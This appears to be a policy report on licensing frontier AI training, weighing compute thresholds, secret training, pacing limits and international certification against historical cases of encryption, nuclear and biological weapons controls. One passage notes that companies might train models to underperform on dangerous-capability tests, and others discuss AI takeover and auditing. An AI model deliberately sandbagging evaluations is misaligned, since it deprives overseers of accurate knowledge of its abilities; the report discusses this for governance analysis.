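No court can fine a major power, so the penalty for cheating may be no more than the collapse of the agreement. If a government values the agreement at 10 and a secret lead at 30, it will cheat even if it is sure to be caught afterwards. Heavier penalties, such as the loss of access to foreign chips, could change this. So could detection early enough to take away the lead, or a government's own fear of what it would be building. That fear could matter most. A leader who thinks a secret superintelligence might escape control has much less to gain from building one, though the risk might look acceptable if the other side seemed about to cheat first.

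A small group of rogue academics or extremists may not respond to penalties at all, because they could be acting out of conviction and have few assets to seize. Their limited computing power stops them instead (see the first two rows of the table). A group with 1,000 chips and $45 million would need eight years to reach 10^26 operations. As long as that is true, the deterrence condition hardly matters for such groups.

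Secret training will become easier. If the compute needed to train frontier models fell as fast as it did for the image classifiers that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over four years. A site with 1,000 chips could then produce it in 290 days, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't expect inspectors to reliably find sites that small. A compute threshold gets weaker as training takes less compute and becomes easier to spread over many places.

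A regulator could respond by lowering the threshold, but it would then have to monitor many more sites. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would forbid training above a set amount of computation, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A group with 100 chips could exceed the lowest limit in 290 days, in a site the size of a shipping container.

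## What happened when earlier technologies were restricted?

Governments have tried to restrict encryption, nuclear weapons and biological weapons, and enough time has passed to see how rivals responded. These cases are useful comparisons, though none directly tests an AI licence. The American encryption rules limited exports but not development at home, and the nuclear and biological treaties bind states rather than companies. We can still ask whether each restriction sped up rivals, moved the work elsewhere or drove it into hiding.

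### American limits on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A 56-bit key therefore takes about 65,000 times as many guesses as a 40-bit key.

Until 1996 the US State Department treated encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. Late that year the Clinton administration gave the Commerce Department control of non-military encryption. The department allowed exports of products with keys of up to 56 bits if the manufacturer planned to build in recovery features, which let an authorised person decrypt the contents. Americans could use encryption of any strength within the United States.

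The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes the controls as intended to delay the worldwide spread of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence what companies developed. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would lose some of their ability to intercept messages in the long run, so the policy only had to delay that loss.

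Foreign competitors used American limits on encryption exports in their advertising. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a George Washington University survey, gives examples. The Estonian company Cybernetica promised customers that it had no "political" restrictions on key length. JCP, a British company, warned that amateurs had broken an American export-strength key in 56 hours.

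Brokat, a German company, is the best example of a rival that the rules helped create. It sold German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Within about four years it had 250 employees and half the European internet banking market, according to a 1998 advisory report that Hoffman and colleagues quote. By then encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, because Brokat had used it to enter a much larger business.

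Hoffman and colleagues also counted encryption products made outside the United States and compared the total with an earlier count.

| Country | Products in December 1997 | Products in May 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 119 | 139 |
| Germany | 76 | 104 |
| Japan | 6 | 18 |
| Mexico | 1 | 6 |
| All countries outside the US | 656 | 805 |

The number of countries rose from 29 to 35 as Estonia, Iceland, the Isle of Man, Romania, South Korea and Turkey joined the list. Hoffman and colleagues judged that foreign products were on average as good as American ones.

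They didn't estimate how much of this growth the American rules had caused, and their figures can't show it. They updated only the foreign part of the list, although they expected that the number of American products had risen too. The earlier count had found 963 American products, more than in all other countries combined. If that number also grew by more than a fifth, the foreign share of products didn't rise. Internet commerce was booming, which raised demand for encryption everywhere. The survey also counted products rather than sales, and some additions may have been older products that the previous researchers had missed. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work.

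The rules seem to have had a modest effect. The number of foreign companies that made or distributed encryption products rose by only 8%, from 474 to 512, so most of the growth didn't come from new rivals. Hoffman and colleagues identified only 167 foreign products, about a fifth of the total, that used one of five stronger algorithms. American companies found these products the hardest to match abroad. Some of the other products may have started when the American limit was still 40 bits, so the rules could have affected more than a fifth.

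The rules moved some work abroad. The American companies PGP, RSA and Sun bought foreign expertise and kept it abroad, which let them ship products with strong encryption from countries with looser rules. This took only a few programmers in another country, whereas an AI developer would have to move a data centre. Developers had little reason to hide their work, since strong encryption was legal to make and use in most countries. GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by campaigners for internet freedom, found only a small number of countries with strong domestic controls.

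The controls also seem to have achieved some of the delay that officials wanted. According to a 1996 government study summarised by Hoffman and colleagues, the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of ordinary software. GILC, which opposed the controls, called them the most powerful obstacle to the spread of encryption. Both sides thought the controls were slowing that spread, though they disagreed about whether this was good.

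In January 2000 the US government lifted most of its restrictions on encryption exports. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), companies would submit products for review before sale and report their exports afterwards. The government kept its power to license sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, military organisations and countries of concern. It therefore stopped trying to delay the spread of encryption but could still monitor the industry.

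### Did secrecy give Britain a reason to build the bomb?

The United States began its nuclear policy with a much stricter rule, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which stopped the sharing of nuclear secrets with other countries. These included Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the first atomic bombs. On 8 January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build a British bomb, and Britain tested one in 1952. The restriction seems to have led an ally to become a nuclear power.

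The British records make that less likely. Clement Attlee, the prime minister, believed the bomb had changed the whole nature of war. The ministers' committee on atomic matters, set up in August 1945, leaned towards building a bomb throughout its discussions, according to *The decision to build a British atomic bomb* (2022), an article on a British government history blog. A British Academy list of cabinet papers includes a memorandum by Attlee on the atomic bomb dated 28 August 1945, eleven months before the American act became law.

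The act probably didn't create Britain's desire for a bomb, but it removed the option of relying on American help and forced Britain to repeat expensive work. Congress loosened the law in 1958, after Britain had developed a hydrogen bomb and Soviet advances had shaken American confidence. The allied governments that lost access to Anthropic's Mythos in June 2026 faced a similar choice between waiting for Washington and building their own.

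The act didn't preserve the American monopoly either. President Truman insisted that the Soviet Union would "never" develop a bomb, as Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager recount in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024), even though the physicist Robert Oppenheimer argued that it soon would. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, but its programme had begun during the war and had the help of spies, so it's hard to attribute the test to the act.

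### Why there are nine nuclear powers instead of 25

In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. Today nine do. The main agreement against their spread is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and has more than 190 members. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In exchange, they get help with civilian nuclear power. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* reports that no country has managed to produce a nuclear weapon while subject to the treaty and its inspections. North Korea withdrew from the treaty three years before its first nuclear test.

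The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may not be the reason most of its members haven't built nuclear weapons, because countries chose whether to join. A country that never wanted a bomb could sign without giving anything up, and the treaty would then seem to have worked. Another country might sign reluctantly under pressure from allies and really be constrained. Both would have reason to say they had never wanted a bomb, so researchers can't easily tell them apart.

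CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 quantitative studies of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Small changes in the data can alter such results, since few countries have built a bomb and historians disagree about when secret programmes started and ended.

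Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most careful attempt to measure the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They matched members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join, and estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for a member. If those are the chances of starting a programme in any one year, the chances over a decade are about 50% and 11%. Fuhrmann and Lupu couldn't measure everything that makes a government want a bomb, but CSIS says the unmeasured factors would have to be quite large to reverse the result.

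American sanctions seem to have helped too. Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of the political scientist. Miller credits a policy launched in 1976 that made American military and economic support depend on giving up nuclear weapons. It persuaded even South Korea and Taiwan to stop, although both faced serious threats and had already started programmes.

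*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that a credible threat of sanctions deters countries that depend on the United States from starting nuclear weapons programs, because they have a lot to lose. The countries that start anyway are isolated and expect to survive sanctions, so the sanctions that the United States actually imposes mostly fail. Counting only those cases makes the policy look like a failure. AI licensing could look ineffective for the same reason, because fines would fall mainly on companies that the threat of a fine had failed to deter.

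Controls on nuclear technology have a weaker record. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examines the gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium for reactors or bombs. Engineers developed the basic design in the 1960s, when it was difficult to copy. The design stayed the same while manufacturing improved everywhere. In *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview, Kemp said he had examined 21 centrifuge programmes and concluded that the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he found 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with very few people and resources.

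Yet most countries with centrifuges, such as Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. Kemp thinks they valued their economic and security ties more than a bomb, especially when nobody was threatening them. This fits well with Miller's results. The technology spread despite the controls, while the number of countries that wanted to use it for weapons fell. But Kemp thinks technology controls still matter for a few states, such as Libya and possibly Iraq, whose institutions were bad at running a research programme.

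### The states that tried to hide

Restrictions did drive nuclear work into secrecy. In *Seeking the Bomb*, the political scientist Vipin Narang studied successful and unsuccessful attempts to get a bomb. According to Switzer's (2024) review of the book, ten states tried to build one in secret and only South Africa succeeded. Researchers may have missed some secret programmes that governments abandoned early, in which case the true success rate would be even lower.

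Israel, Pakistan and North Korea all got the bomb by a more reliable route, which Narang calls sheltered pursuit, in which a powerful ally knows or suspects what a country is doing and lets it continue. The United States tolerated Pakistan's programme because it wanted Pakistani help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Governments' unwillingness to enforce the rule on useful partners was therefore a bigger weakness than their inability to detect cheating. A US government whose military depends on a particular AI company could also be tempted not to enforce licensing rules on that company.

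Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon in secret, even though it had joined the NPT and inspectors visited it regularly. After the 1991 Gulf War, investigators found a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. Experts later concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from its first test. Inspectors had mainly checked whether the sites Iraq declared were peaceful, so they could miss work elsewhere. A regulator that inspected only licensed data centres could miss AI development elsewhere for the same reason.

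The IAEA responded by committing to check that countries' declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997 it approved a stronger inspection agreement, which 133 countries had concluded by the time CSIS wrote. Iraq had bought equipment from Western companies, so exporting countries also tightened their rules. In 1992 their association, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, began to control items with both civilian and nuclear uses, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Road Ahead for Export Controls*. The stronger system still has gaps; the IAEA largely missed a Syrian reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007.

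As the main suppliers tightened their rules, some of the trade moved to countries with weaker controls. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's centrifuge work, ran a network that sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Blackford (2005), in *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network*, attributes part of the network's success to inadequate enforcement of export controls in Malaysia and South Africa. Braun and Chyba describe how newer suppliers began to support each other, either directly between governments or through private companies. Malaysia later became a route for smuggled AI chips too.

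Permitted work can also make secret work easier to find. Miller (2017) argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that a civilian nuclear programme makes a weapons programme alongside it more likely to be detected. Inspectors have a reason to visit, and foreign suppliers know what the country has bought. This gives some support for licensing AI development instead of banning it, since a licensed company has to let the regulator inspect it.

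### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspection system. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that the governments that signed didn't believe inspection was possible, and signed anyway because cheating didn't seem a critical threat. Biological weapons could harm the side that used them, and the major powers already had nuclear weapons. British analysts judged that germ warfare added almost nothing to the deterrent effect of a hydrogen bomb.

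The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people and claimed to develop civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

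Of the three cases, the Biological Weapons Convention gives the most support to the fear that restrictions lead to concealment. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons long before the convention was agreed in 1972, but the convention gave it a reason to disguise the programme. The convention also didn't reassure Soviet officials about the United States, which had renounced biological weapons in 1969. Ken Alibek, who helped to run Biopreparat, part of the Soviet programme, before he moved to the United States, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the American programme was continuing in secret. The convention applied to both countries, but in practice it was one-sided because neither government could check on the other.

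A biological weapons programme was also much easier to disguise than a nuclear one, because growing bacteria for vaccines takes much of the same equipment as growing them for weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that some national rules allow governments to do otherwise forbidden research to develop countermeasures, which makes it even harder for outsiders to judge what a laboratory is for.

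The convention may have done some good despite the Soviet violation. *Our WMD treaties are working* argues that agreements on weapons of mass destruction, including this one, have curbed the weapons' spread and use. Kemp thinks the stigma of biological and chemical weapons discourages other states from seeking them. No government now admits to having biological weapons. But it's hard to know how many governments would have wanted them without the convention, for the same reason it's hard to measure the effect of the NPT.

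### Which of these does AI resemble?

The three technologies differ in how much it costs to start, how many suppliers there are, how easily outsiders can see the work and whether anyone inspects it.

| | Encryption | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of entry | A few programmers | Very high at first, lower since the 1980s | Modest for a state | Billions of dollars, but much less for older abilities |
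| Visibility | Products on open sale | Large plants and radioactive traces | Laboratories that look civilian | Large data centres, whose use is hard to see from outside |
| Suppliers | Companies in dozens of countries | A few dozen exporting states | Many, mostly civilian | Very few makers of advanced chips |
| Inspection | None abroad | International, in states without the bomb | None | No international system yet |
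| Result of restriction | Open foreign competition | Few new nuclear powers, and mostly failed secret programmes | A huge secret programme | Too early to tell |

AI algorithms, data and finished models are as easy to copy as encryption software, but AI chips are more like nuclear material because they have few suppliers. Emery-Xu and colleagues think controlling the physical equipment may even be more feasible for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. A licence for large training runs would therefore have better prospects than the encryption rules did, but a rule against sharing finished models would face the same difficulties as those rules.

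Work inside a data centre is closer to the case of biological weapons, because a rival government without access to the site would have to guess what was being done there, as Soviet officials guessed about American laboratories.

Emery-Xu and colleagues consider non-proliferation a possible foundation for governing AI, but give several reasons it may work less well than it did for nuclear weapons. Only specialists handle nuclear material, whereas billions of people will use AI, and running a trained model takes far less equipment than creating it. AI chips may also be too important to ordinary business for other countries to accept limits on them. If AI gives small groups the means to cause mass destruction, even a few leaks could be disastrous. Governments may also refuse inspections because a cyberweapon, unlike a missile, loses much of its value once a rival knows about it.

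The most important reason Emery-Xu and colleagues give is that the incentive to keep going may not weaken with AI as it did with nuclear weapons. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a first strike and retaliate, an extra warhead added little to their security, so they were able to agree on limits. With AI, each improvement might continue to bring a large advantage in war or business. If so, fewer competitors would mean fewer dangerous projects, but the remaining competitors would still have reason to take risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe a more hopeful possibility, in which researchers learn to make one class of powerful AI systems safe and nobody gains much from building anything else.

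Limiting the number of countries with nuclear weapons didn't stop the arms race between the leading ones. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, and the world's total number of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s. An AI agreement on the same model would keep newcomers out but leave the United States and China free to compete.

Stopping that competition would require something with no clear precedent. Emery-Xu and colleagues examined arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no case in which major powers accepted verified limits on a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention is not a counterexample, because nuclear weapons were the substitute. The United States left the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences once such defences began to look practical. In 1946 an American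 government report concluded that inspection alone offered "no prospect of security" against nuclear weapons. It proposed that an international body control uranium and thorium, including the mines, but the plan failed.

This history is less discouraging for a domestic licence, because companies develop most frontier AI, and a government can punish them far more easily than it can punish a nuclear power. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this as an advantage over the nuclear case, but they don't expect governments to leave AI to companies for long. If they are right, a licence would become less effective as states take over the most advanced projects.

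The nuclear bargain also worked partly because few countries wanted a bomb badly enough to make the necessary sacrifices. Many more will want advanced AI, since it can earn money and improve public services as well as strengthen an army. The NPT offered its members civilian nuclear power, and Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could offer access to models that stay on their owners' computers. Countries would get most of the benefits without being able to copy the technology. But they would have to trust the owners to keep the service running, which is harder after the June 2026 order.

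## Which features of a licence make racing or concealment less likely?

A government that licenses AI must choose which models need permission and at what stage, what the licence limits, and how officials reach their decisions. These choices affect what a developer can gain by racing or hiding its work, and a choice that discourages one can encourage the other. For example, limiting research inside companies slows a race more than limiting releases does, but it also gives companies more to hide.

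### Which models should need permission?

Most proposals use a compute threshold, because officials have to decide which projects to examine before anyone knows what the models can do. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that developers often discover a model's abilities only after training or even releasing it. A high threshold also exempts most of the industry, so developers far below it have no reason to hide their work. Belfield expected such a threshold to affect only a few companies, each training a model above it once or twice a year.

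Developers near the threshold of 10^26 operations have a reason to stop just short of it, or to move some of the work to a stage that the law doesn't count. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that nearly every law on frontier AI assumed that progress came mainly from larger pretraining runs. By then, companies had begun to get large gains from "reasoning" models, which use more compute when answering a user's question. The EU's AI Act counts the cumulative compute used for training, and Caputo thought regulators would have to stretch that wording quite far to cover the new methods.

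Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations, and a developer uses 8 × 10^25 for pretraining and the same amount again to improve the model by trial and error. A rule that counts only pretraining would not cover this model, although the total is 60% above the threshold.

Caputo also suspected that pretraining was running out of useful data. Pretraining evidently still matters, since Anthropic presented a delay to it as a safety measure. But a rule on pretraining alone might achieve little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that six weeks without pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

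A regulator could instead count all the compute a company uses for research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on a company's total research compute, a progressive tax below the cap, and a separate limit on single training runs as a backstop. The tax is meant for harms that grow gradually and the cap for dangers that could appear suddenly. Because the tax rises in steps, a developer would gain less by stopping just below any one threshold.

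Testing for dangerous abilities comes closer to what governments care about, but it rewards a developer whose model does badly on the test. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies might train their models to underperform, but thinks inspectors could usually catch this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and having AI auditors search the company's research records.

Some dangers have no agreed test. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a plan for federal regulation that OpenAI published in June 2026. The plan would require evaluations of loss of control and of AI's ability to improve itself, but nobody yet knows how to measure either. It also never defines "severe risk", a term on which several of its rules depend. Khan compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed that law, officials still hadn't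 settled which incidents companies had to report.

Compute and capability triggers would probably work best together. A company's research compute could determine whether it has to admit inspectors, and capability tests could determine what it may do next. If the company manipulated a test, the inspectors would still be there and might notice.

### Release, training or internal use?

A rule that covers only release leaves companies free to race internally. Turan (2026), in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*, reported that in June 2026 Amodei compared AI models to aeroplanes and wanted the government to be able to block or reverse their release. By November he wanted the government to be able to stop training and internal use as well.

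One advantage of release delays over limits on research is that they also slow Chinese developers who learn from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States so closely. It concludes that release delays would probably preserve the American lead and might widen it, whereas limits on compute or on AI-assisted research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. A government worried mainly about China would therefore prefer to delay releases, while one worried about the race between American companies would have to limit what those companies do before release. A government could also combine the two measures.

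Inspectors need much deeper access to enforce limits on a company's internal work. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) explains that a company can get round almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips, even if the rule doesn't mention compute. For example, if the law bars a company from using a new model for research for two months, an inspector who watches only the model's official servers won't notice a copy running somewhere else. Lifland wants companies to report regularly how they divide all their compute, and independent auditors to check the figures.

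Companies understandably object that inspectors would see their most valuable secrets. thezvi reports that Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same access as employees but haven't fully provided it, partly for this reason. An audit of compute is less intrusive, because the public report needs to contain only percentages. But the auditor still has to see enough to confirm that the work labelled "customers" is really for customers, so the companies' secrets are safe only if the auditor protects them.

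Companies can't easily set such limits among themselves. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, American competition law may treat an agreement to slow development as an illegal deal to restrict output, and existing exemptions offer only partial protection. A licence would solve that problem for companies that want to slow down but fear being sued for agreeing with competitors to do so.

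### Four ways to limit the speed

More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter calling for tools to pace AI development. The AI Futures Project then outlined four kinds of limit that the United States could impose on its own. The numbers are the project's examples.

| Limit | What a company would have to do | How it might get round the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Use all its compute to serve customers | Stockpile AI-generated training data, and keep making its models cheaper to run |
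| Minimum shares | Use at least 70% of its compute for customers and 25% for safety research | Have a customer generate training data and send it back |
| Age limit | Do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Disguise research as other work |
| Risk ceiling | Keep its estimated risk of an existential catastrophe below 1% a month | Persuade the assessors that its models are safe |

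The group would start with the pause, which takes the least preparation, then replace it with either the minimum shares or the age limit, and move to the risk ceiling once assessors were ready.

Under the minimum shares, companies would have an incentive to label ordinary research as safety research, and inspectors would struggle to tell the two apart. The group would therefore make companies publish the code and results of all work done with the safety share. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay for the work alone but share the benefit with all its competitors. However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. Chinese competitors could also read the published results. For these reasons, the group would begin with a safety share of about 5%, let companies withhold some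 details with an auditor's approval, and raise the share if the arrangement worked.

How much these limits would slow AI depends on how much research needs compute. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that a company with a tenth of the research compute would progress about six times more slowly, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8 times. Under Gan's square-root assumption, the same cut would slow progress only about threefold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds that halving the growth of compute would also halve the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. But its model rules out AI rapidly improving itself without more chips, the case that most worries supporters of pacing.

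In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a simpler version that caps capability research at 15% of a company's compute. Their example company now uses 64%, so the cap would cut its research compute to about a quarter. If the six-fold estimate holds proportionally for smaller cuts, progress would be about a third as fast, or half as fast on Gan's assumption. Larsen and Dean expect a cap starting in January 2027 to delay the fastest phase of AI self-improvement by about a year. They think this is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to arrange something more durable.

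The age limit, by contrast, has the most effect when AI is speeding up research the most. If new models helped little with research, companies would lose little by using old ones, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself could support the rule and expect it to do little harm. The limit would also reduce the advantage of finishing first, since the leading company couldn't immediately use its new model to extend its lead. Some advantage would remain because the nine-month wait starts when training ends, so a company that finishes earlier can also use its model for research earlier.

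The risk ceiling is the most flexible of the four limits because a company could satisfy it by slowing down, choosing a safer design or monitoring its models more closely. If three companies each ran a risk of 1% a month, the combined chance of catastrophe would reach 40% in about 17 months. The group itself calls the ceiling "enormously high" and notes that American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours.

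The ceiling also depends on judgement more than the other limits do. Officials could use a vague risk estimate to punish a company they disliked, which is much harder with a fixed share of compute that applies to everybody. By November, the group's blog was arguing that approval should not be based on safety arguments for now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares this kind of approval to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. Westover adds that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors under pressure would probably approve such models anyway, and companies would carry on as before, but with official approval. Fixed limits avoid this, but they slow harmless work as much as dangerous work.

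### Loosening the limit if a rival speeds up

The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States could relax its risk ceiling if China accelerated, and respond in kind if China adopted similar regulation. The option to relax the ceiling would address a problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where regulating only one of two firms can start a race because the other no longer has to fear that the regulated firm will speed up. China would have less to gain from accelerating if it knew that American companies would then be allowed to do the same.

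But the clause would also give American companies a reason to exaggerate China's progress, and evidence about unreleased Chinese models will usually be ambiguous. If Washington loosened the limit because of a false alarm, China might respond to the American acceleration, starting the race the clause was meant to prevent. Congress could reduce this risk by stating in advance what evidence would count and who would assess it, preferably not the companies.

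The size of each step matters too. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training compute leads to unusually rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or companies evade it, and if they can then largely catch up to where they would have been without it. Companies that must use most of their chips to serve customers would probably keep buying more chips. If the government then raised the permitted research share from 5% to 65% overnight, research compute would rise thirteenfold. Raising the share by a few points at a time would avoid most of the jump and let the government stop if China slowed down again.

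### Amodei's five principles

The outline for legislation that Amodei published on 30 November combines several of these ideas. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises the five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before they start training it, use it internally or release it, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit models. Officials could block a release, or internal training and use, through a clearly defined procedure.
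3. Independent evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees.
4. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and officials could extend the wait.
5. Officials could stop the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching safety and security.

The first three principles mainly make concealment harder. Lifland supports all three, but thezvi doubts that the risk assessments would constrain a company that wanted to game them. Anthropic has written one safety document to comply with a California law and keeps another as its actual policy. Inspectors who can compare a company's report with what it is doing would make this kind of gaming harder, so the first principle depends heavily on the third.

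The waiting period directly slows AI development. Amodei, quoted in Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, calls it a "control rod" for the process in which AI helps to build better AI. It is a shorter version of the age limit, lasting at most a third of the nine months that the AI Futures Project suggested. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

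That estimate generously assumes that the wait applies to even small improvements. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could advance in many small steps without ever waiting. Regulators could close this gap by comparing each new model with the best one that has completed its wait, rather than with the previous version.

The fifth principle is close to the approval system that Westover criticises, and it would work only if officials were willing to refuse a company that had already spent billions on a model. Some critics want a stricter rule. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams, has proposed with Senator Bernie Sanders a ban on AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Lifland would stop AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China, because he thinks making the risk very small would take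 many years, far longer than the American lead.

### Extending the rule to other countries

Dario Amodei would combine domestic regulation with restrictions on China's access to chips and American models, similar to those Anthropic proposed in May, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). These restrictions slow a rival down but give it no reason to regulate itself.

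Belfield proposes making access to advanced chips conditional on regulation. Within a country, only companies that accepted oversight could accumulate enough of these chips to train a frontier model. Internationally, a new agency would check whether each country regulated frontier AI adequately, and countries without its certificate couldn't import the chips. A developer that moved abroad to escape a licence would then either need another licence or struggle to get enough chips. Belfield thinks this could be easier to enforce than controls on nuclear equipment, because many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, whereas each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of goods with both civilian and nuclear uses has 6 to 59.

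*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and co-authors, 2023) proposes a related system based on civil aviation. In aviation, an international body audits how well each country supervises its own airlines, and other countries can restrict airlines from a country that falls short. For AI, a similar body would certify governments and leave them to regulate their own companies. Countries in the system would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting chips to them. The import ban would still put some pressure on an excluded country that had learned to make its own chips, because it would still want customers abroad.

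Whether excluded countries would comply probably depends on their alternatives. Singapore, Malaysia or Brazil couldn't build an advanced chip industry soon enough to be useful, so they would have good reason to seek a certificate. Similarly, threats of American sanctions over nuclear weapons worked best on countries that depended on the United States. China is building its own supply and already can't legally buy Nvidia's best chips, so threatening to withhold them would change little.

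An offer to sell China better chips in return for regulation would be a stronger incentive, but Beijing has been reluctant to let its companies buy even the chips Washington allows. Beijing might also suspect that the United States would withdraw the offer later. China's existing approval system would not qualify it for a certificate under Belfield's plan, because the system doesn't cover training. Certification would most likely prevent developers from escaping to smaller countries without bringing in China, the rival that matters most. Belfield expects that building such institutions could take years or decades, and says the case for them would be much weaker if progress stopped depending on ever more compute.

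### Published rules, deadlines and protection for people who speak up

Unpredictable decisions give companies a reason to tell officials as little as possible. After the June 2026 order against Anthropic, Rasser proposed a review agency with powers and limits set by law. It would normally have 30 days to review a model before release and would have to explain its findings in writing. If a threat were urgent, it could complete an emergency review in 72 hours and issue a temporary order, followed by independent checks and a written decision within 30 days. Developers could challenge orders in court, and orders would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. Fixed terms for its leaders and protected funding would make the agency harder for politicians to control.

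These deadlines wouldn't necessarily have shortened the 18-day suspension in June. A choice of milder remedies would have been a bigger improvement. Rasser suggests that a narrow way around a model's safeguards might require only a fix and some monitoring. A company that expects this response has much less reason to hide a flaw than one that expects to lose its product worldwide.

Published criteria can help companies cheat if they reveal exactly what inspectors will test. A regulator can limit this by publishing the standard but keeping some test questions private. Officials also need to update the rules as AI advances, but Khan warns that an agency that is always revising its standards is always open to influence from the companies with the most expertise. She wants public consultation and written reasons for each change, which would slow revisions but give smaller developers advance notice.

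A licensing law also has to settle whether developers must wait when the regulator misses a deadline. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer could release the model anyway, and the government's evaluators couldn't block a release even if they finished on time. Khan points out that the requirement would be only as strong as the evaluators' capacity to keep up. If models had to wait instead, the government's lack of staff would delay developers, as it did Apple in China. The regulator could be allowed one short extension, with written reasons, after which the developer could release the model. That would be reasonable for a product with modest risks, but hard to defend for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon.

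Legal protection for employees who report violations would make it harder to hide work at known sites, where concealment is most plausible. The AI Futures Project thinks that if penalties were harsh enough, employee interviews and whistleblower protection might suffice to check how companies divide their compute. Outside researchers need protection too, since a report from Amazon's researchers led to the June order.

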